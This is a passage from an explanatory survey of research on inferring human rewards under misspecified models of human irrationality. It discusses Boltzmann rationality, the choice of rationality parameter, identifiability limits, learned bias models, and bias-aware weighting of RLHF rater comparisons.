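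The condition can fail even in natural problems. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A nearly optimal person's probability of going up, as a function of $\theta$, then has two peaks.

The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person whose discount rate is $\gamma^*$ when the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, Hong and colleagues bound the model error by

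$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 160 nats. A model that called every choice a coin toss would have an error of at most 0.69.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Experiments give a better idea of the typical error. Hong and colleagues built three gridworlds in which a person can settle at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily, while the learner assumed that they were noisily optimal. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the error in the human model, and small model errors came with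 small reward errors.

The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters accelerate the craft, and another had not finished learning the game.

In the most realistic test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues first gave the learner a model of a near-optimal player, then gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model got closer to the imitated behaviour, the error in the inferred pad position shrank. There was no sign that a small modelling error could cause a disastrous error in the inference.

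This result is encouraging, but the test was easy for the learner. Its model of the human moved in a straight line towards the exact policy that had generated the data, and the reward it had to infer was a single number. A researcher who adds one bias at a time to a human model has no guarantee of such direct progress, because correcting one error can expose another.

### Why the two papers do not conflict

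Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a wrong model of the human can be disastrous for reward inference, and a year later Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found that inference degrades gradually. These findings can both be true, partly because they concern model errors of different sizes. The 2021 paper modelled strongly biased people as Boltzmann-rational, and a linear bound is weak when the model error is large. In the near-and-far example with $\beta = 2$, if the far reward is worth 3, the right-hand side of the bound is about 114, but the largest possible squared error is $(3 - 0.5)^2 = 6.25$, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible error.

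They also used different measures. Log loss penalizes a learner for being confident and wrong, and it can grow without limit, as it does in that example. Squared error depends only on the learner's best guess. The Boltzmann learner guesses 0.5 whether it has seen one near choice or a hundred, so its average squared error stays at 3.1. It would get 1.6 by ignoring the behaviour and guessing the midpoint, 1.75.

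Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward best fits the person's behaviour under the true human model. They treat identifiability as a separate problem, but some biases make the reward impossible to identify from behaviour. The myopic person acts the same whether the far reward is worth 0.5 or 3, so the learner couldn't infer which value is true even with the right model, though a wrong model can still make it confident in one of them.

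### How rational to assume people are

A learner that sticks with the Boltzmann model still has to choose $\beta$. The near-and-far example shows how much this matters:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Average log loss after one choice | Average log loss after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that overestimating $\beta$ is usually worse than underestimating it. They proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. In the example, if the far reward is worth 3, the near choice gives up 2 units, so its likelihood is at most $e^{-2\beta}$. A low $\beta$ keeps the posterior closer to the prior, so a suboptimal choice distorts the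 inferred reward less.

Chan, Critch and Dragan also argue that a low $\beta$ is safe with a perfectly rational person, because the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. This fails when the candidate rewards differ in size. In the example behind Proposition 2, a rational person with $\theta = 1$ always takes the first action, and a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ fits this best with $\theta = 4$, the highest value available. Each choice favours $\theta = 4$ over $\theta = 1$ by odds of 1.34 to 1. At $\beta = 10$ the odds are almost even, so the higher $\beta$ does less harm here. Erring towards a low $\beta$ is sensible when the person makes mistakes, but it isn't always right.

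Estimating $\beta$ from data is better still. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people known rewards, observed their choices, fitted $\beta$, and then used it to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than the common default of $\beta = 1$ for people who were myopic or cared mostly about the highest reward along the way, but made no difference for optimists. The fitted value varied a lot from one reward to another, and with extreme optimism or pessimism the Boltzmann model did not fit well under any reward. Even where fitting $\beta$ helped, a learner with the true model of the bias often did much better.

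In the near-and-far example, fitting would give $\beta = 0$, because a person who chooses 1 over 3 as readily as 1 over 0.5 looks random under a Boltzmann model. The learner would then ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Fitting $\beta$ protects the learner from harm here, but no setting of the Boltzmann model describes how the person actually chooses.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting with seven volunteers in a gridworld with slippery controls. Fitting improved inference from the volunteers' demonstrations but made little difference to inference from their comparisons of pairs of routes, a task they did almost perfectly.

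Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take this further by giving each human judgement its own $\beta$. A language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced the judgement, and $\beta$ falls towards zero as that probability rises. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who by default preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The AI model trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way. Like a low fitted $\beta$, the method limits the damage from a bias by giving the judgement less weight, but it doesn't extract the extra information that a correct model of the bias could.

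### What the standard models tolerate

With unlimited data, the question becomes which kinds of error a model of the human can contain without making the inferred reward wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for a learner that sees the person's whole policy and considers every possible reward. It uses two standards of success. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

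The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often, whatever form their noise takes. This guarantee covers noise but not systematic bias. It holds for a person who occasionally takes the near reward when the far one is better, but not for someone who usually does.

The stricter standard allows only one kind of error, a wrong $\beta$. This only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so every policy keeps its rank. This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who gave their learners little data and a fixed list of candidate rewards, and also studied people who were not Boltzmann-rational at all. A learner scored by log loss would still be penalized, because it would become confident in the wrong number.

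Reward inference that assumes perfect rationality fails under either standard if the human deviates from it at all. With any of the usual models of the human, inference also fails if the discount rate or the transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even a tiny error in either can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

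The problem comes from the family of rewards described earlier, in which a bonus for being in a state offsets the discounted bonus of the next state. The bonuses cancel only at the discount rate the learner assumes. If the true rate differs by 0.01, a bonus of 1,000 leaves a distortion of 10, and the distortion can be arbitrarily large because the bonus can be. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the earlier paper's results on wrong human models and learns its human model from data instead of assuming one.

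These are worst cases, and they depend on the learner considering such odd rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. Chan, Critch and Dragan's tests used a short list of candidates, which is probably part of why a wrong discount rate did limited harm in them.

Skalse and Abate also object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because two rewards can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If one action is worth 0.001 more than another, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 50.025% of the time, and if it is worth 0.001 less, 49.975%. A tiny modelling error could therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal matters little to someone who barely cares either way, but a machine that pursues the inferred reward as hard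 as it can will consistently choose the wrong action.

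## Applying the findings to real people and human feedback

The simulated learners could gain from irrationality because they had the model that produced the behaviour. For a real person, somebody has to find that model first. Chan and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this, and thought it was probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally.

### What behaviour cannot settle

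In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a model of a person's irrationality cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. Their learner is given the person's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. One possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward.

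Take the junction again, with a snack worth 1 on the left and a café three steps along the corridor on the right. Someone turns left every time. At least four planners explain this:

| Planner | Worth of the meal, if this planner is right |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | Less than 1.23 |
| Takes the best action within two steps | Anything |
| Takes the worst action | More than 1.23 |
| Turns left regardless | Anything |

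The planner that takes the worst action sounds silly, but it is the hardest to rule out. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R)$$

A person who maximises $R$ and a person who minimises $-R$ act identically in every situation, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. A machine that wrongly inferred $-R$ would pursue whatever the person wants least.

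Scientists usually break this sort of tie by choosing the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a pair that fits can't be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. But an explanation in which the person would follow the policy whatever they wanted is only slightly longer than that program, so it is among the simplest available. Negating both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the true pair is about as simple as its opposite.

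Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that the true pair is more complex than the empty explanations because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full model of those people would need to include the strength of the effect for each. One weakness of the argument is that complexity, measured by program length, depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong set such languages aside as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

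Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. They call these normative assumptions.

At the junction, a little extra information is enough to identify how the person plans. If the learner is given that the meal is worth 4 to this person, it can rule out the first planner, because someone who took the best action would have turned right. If the café is then moved to one step from the junction and the person turns right, the learner can also rule out the planners that take the worst action or always turn left, since both would still have turned left. Of the four planners, only the one with a two-step horizon remains. The learner can then use this planner in places where the meal's value is unknown, provided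 the person plans the same way there.

### Learning the model from known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on a large scale with simulated people in random gridworlds. They gave their learner 8,000 policies, along with the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The learner used those 7,000 pairs to train a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the Bellman update. For each of the other 1,000 policies, it then adjusted a guessed reward until the network's output matched the policy.

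A second version had no known rewards and assumed instead that people are close to optimal. The learner first trained the network to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Without the initial training, the same procedure recovered only about 3% of the available reward, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's result.

The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward. The averages cover six people without noise (one optimal and five biased) and noisy versions of the same six.

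| How the learner modelled the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Neural planner, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% |

Learning from known rewards beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 10 points overall. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network outweighed the gain. They based this on the optimal person, for whom the exact planner earned 98% and the learned one 87%. In their full results, however, the learned planner averaged 90% and the exact planner 72%. The exact planner did better with all six noiseless people, including the biased ones, but did badly with most of the noisy ones, which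 lowered its average. Real people are noisy as well as biased, so the results for noisy people, in the right-hand column, are probably the better guide.

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without the planner. In the same gridworlds, this matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-reward method for every type of simulated person. It also worked with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal and never included picking up the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

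In another test, the demonstrations were aimed at the wrong place, always offset from the goal by the same rule. The method did much better with these than with very noisy demonstrations aimed at the right place. This fits the 2021 finding, because a consistent error destroys no information if the learner can work out the rule and reverse it.

The method needs a lot of data. Most of the robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the robot covered half the distance in a simple reaching task and 2% in the pick-and-place task. The people the robot meets later must also behave like those in the training data.

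Neither study used human behaviour. With real people, nobody knows the true rewards for certain. Experimenters can assume that volunteers want the money or points on offer, but that is a normative assumption too.

### Fitting one bias

Another option is to take a bias from psychology and estimate only its strength. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for limited attention. In their model, a driver notices a set of objects $C$ and then drives as well as possible as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of noticing a particular set is

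$$P(C \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

$V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting drive really goes, $|C|$ is the number of objects the driver has to keep in mind, and $n_i(C)$ is how many of them are of type $i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the bias. In one scene with two ice patches on the route, a driver with a weight of $-10$ for ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, where the driver could slide into a parked car. With a weight of $-100$, the driver goes over both.

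Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small gridworld and estimated three weights for each from their driving. They estimated the weights for ice and traffic cones well but had more difficulty with the weight for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers take it into account whatever their bias, so the bias rarely changes what they do.

Chan, Critch and Dragan also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tends not to notice ice. The learner could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. The real driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often. Under the best-fitting reward, the car mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes missed its destination. None of the rewards the learner could choose made up for the wrong model of the driver's attention.

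The method also worked in ten road scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers. The learner knew the reward throughout, so the method produces a model of the human, which a learner would still have to use to infer an unknown reward.

### Better predictions of real people

Kim and colleagues used data from real pedestrians and drivers, whose planning depth varied with the situation. Their model has one reward and several policies that plan different distances ahead, from 2 to 10 steps on the road, and a separate network mixes the policies. It predicted the next action 9 to 10 percentage points more accurately than standard IRL. A version with one fixed planning depth gained only 6 points on the road and 2.5 on the highway, so much of the improvement came from mixing depths.

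But a learner can predict people's behavior well without learning anything about their reward. A network that imitated the participants without using a reward function was more accurate than Kim and colleagues' model, by 4 points on the road and 8 on the highway.

The inferred reward also changed little. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards from their method and from standard IRL across the situations people had faced, and found an average correlation of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the road and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. So changing the human model altered the reward only a little more than restarting the training did, and the better predictions seem to have come mostly from the planner. There was no true reward to check against, so standard IRL may already have found roughly the right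 one, or both methods may have been wrong in the same way.

### Comparisons of AI answers

People now influence AI models mainly through RLHF. Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers who train AI models on human feedback often ask raters to choose between two answers, then use the Bradley-Terry formula to infer a score for each answer from those choices. This formula is the Boltzmann planner for a single choice between two actions, and developers usually keep its rationality parameter, $\beta$, fixed. The formula treats raters' mistakes as random, so a bias that raters share affects the scores as if it were a difference in quality. Developers then train the AI model to write answers that score highly.

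In a famous psychology question, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, though it cannot be more likely than the first. A reward model fitted to such choices would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

The varying $\beta$ of Horter and colleagues, who cite the 2021 paper as a reason to model irrationality, is meant to prevent this. Its formula is

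$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - D)}}$$

$D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, $c$ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ rises past $c$. The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. If a rater answers the Linda question correctly, that comparison keeps a high $\beta$, even though the question tends to trigger a bias.

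In the main test, with simulated raters biased three to one, the AI model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before tuning. Tuning with a fixed $\beta$ reduced this to about 1.8%, while tuning with the varying $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%. When the raters split evenly between the two answers, the model was correct 47.9% of the time after tuning with a fixed $\beta$ and 82.7% with a varying one.

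The method needs some correct answers to begin with. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the language model's verdicts tended to be wrong, and reversed those verdicts. They also used labelled comparisons to choose $k$ and $c$. The results depended heavily on how well the language model could spot a bias. For the 21 biases it spotted with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For four biases on which it did little better than chance, the share rose by at most 1 point.

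One simple way to learn from a known bias is to reverse the verdicts of a judge who is reliably wrong, but Horter and colleagues' method does not do this with the raters. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct, and a rater is known to pick the wrong one three times out of four. Each choice then lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 50% to 25%. This provides 0.13 nats of information, as much as a choice by someone who is right three times out of four. The formula would need a negative $\beta$ to use this information, but its $\beta$ always lies between 0 and 1, so it can at most ignore the choice.

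This caution is justified because the language model may wrongly flag a bias. A low $\beta$ would then only waste a good comparison, whereas a negative $\beta$ would teach the reward model the opposite of what the rater meant.

### Changing the people instead

The 2021 findings also suggest that if some kinds of irrational behaviour reveal more about a reward, people could learn to behave in those ways while teaching a machine.

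The nearest test comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to get people's comparisons to fit the model a learner assumes, without changing what the people wanted. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. The experiments aimed to have them compare routes by either partial return, which adds up the rewards collected along each route, or regret, which measures how far each route falls short of the best possible driving. Buying a lottery ticket that wins does well on partial return but badly on regret, because buying it was still a poor decision.

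| What the experimenters did | Target | People per group | Closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each route | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the relevant number for each route | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people to calculate it | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
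| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

An experimenter can display the numbers only if they already know the reward, so a developer could use only the training and the rewording. The groups that tested these two were small, and the effects were uneven. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a further experiment with random teleports, a question designed to push people towards a third way of comparing moved them significantly towards regret instead.

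All of this moved people towards a model that the learner already assumed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study irrationality or choose the models for how much they reveal about the reward, but partial return resembles myopia because it ignores where the car goes after the route ends. Training people to use it made their comparisons fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. The researchers attribute this decline to the ambiguity that partial return leaves about the reward. Even a person who follows the learner's model perfectly is a poor teacher if different rewards lead to the same choices under that model.

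### Chan's later view of this research

In 2026 Chan looked back at the 2019 paper on the person and the robot choosing slot machines, which belongs to the same line of research as the 2021 paper. Chan still thought it "quite important to model human suboptimality" when inferring preferences, but the difficulty was turning this into algorithms. The 2019 paper had avoided that problem by training a neural network on a toy task, and Chan thought a simple application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

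Chan was harsher about the wider field, and wrote that people had "largely abandoned the study of reward learning formalisms for a reason". Models in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's reward had proved too hard to apply to large AI systems, and Chan thought they had not been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, developers had settled on the cruder method of fitting a reward model to comparisons.

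Some of this criticism also applies to the 2021 paper, since it studied simulated people and gave the learner the right model of them. Some researchers still study the subject, as the studies from 2025 and 2026 show. RLHF still relies on a model of the rater, usually the Boltzmann model, so developers who use RLHF face the same risk of mistaking a bias that raters share for a preference.
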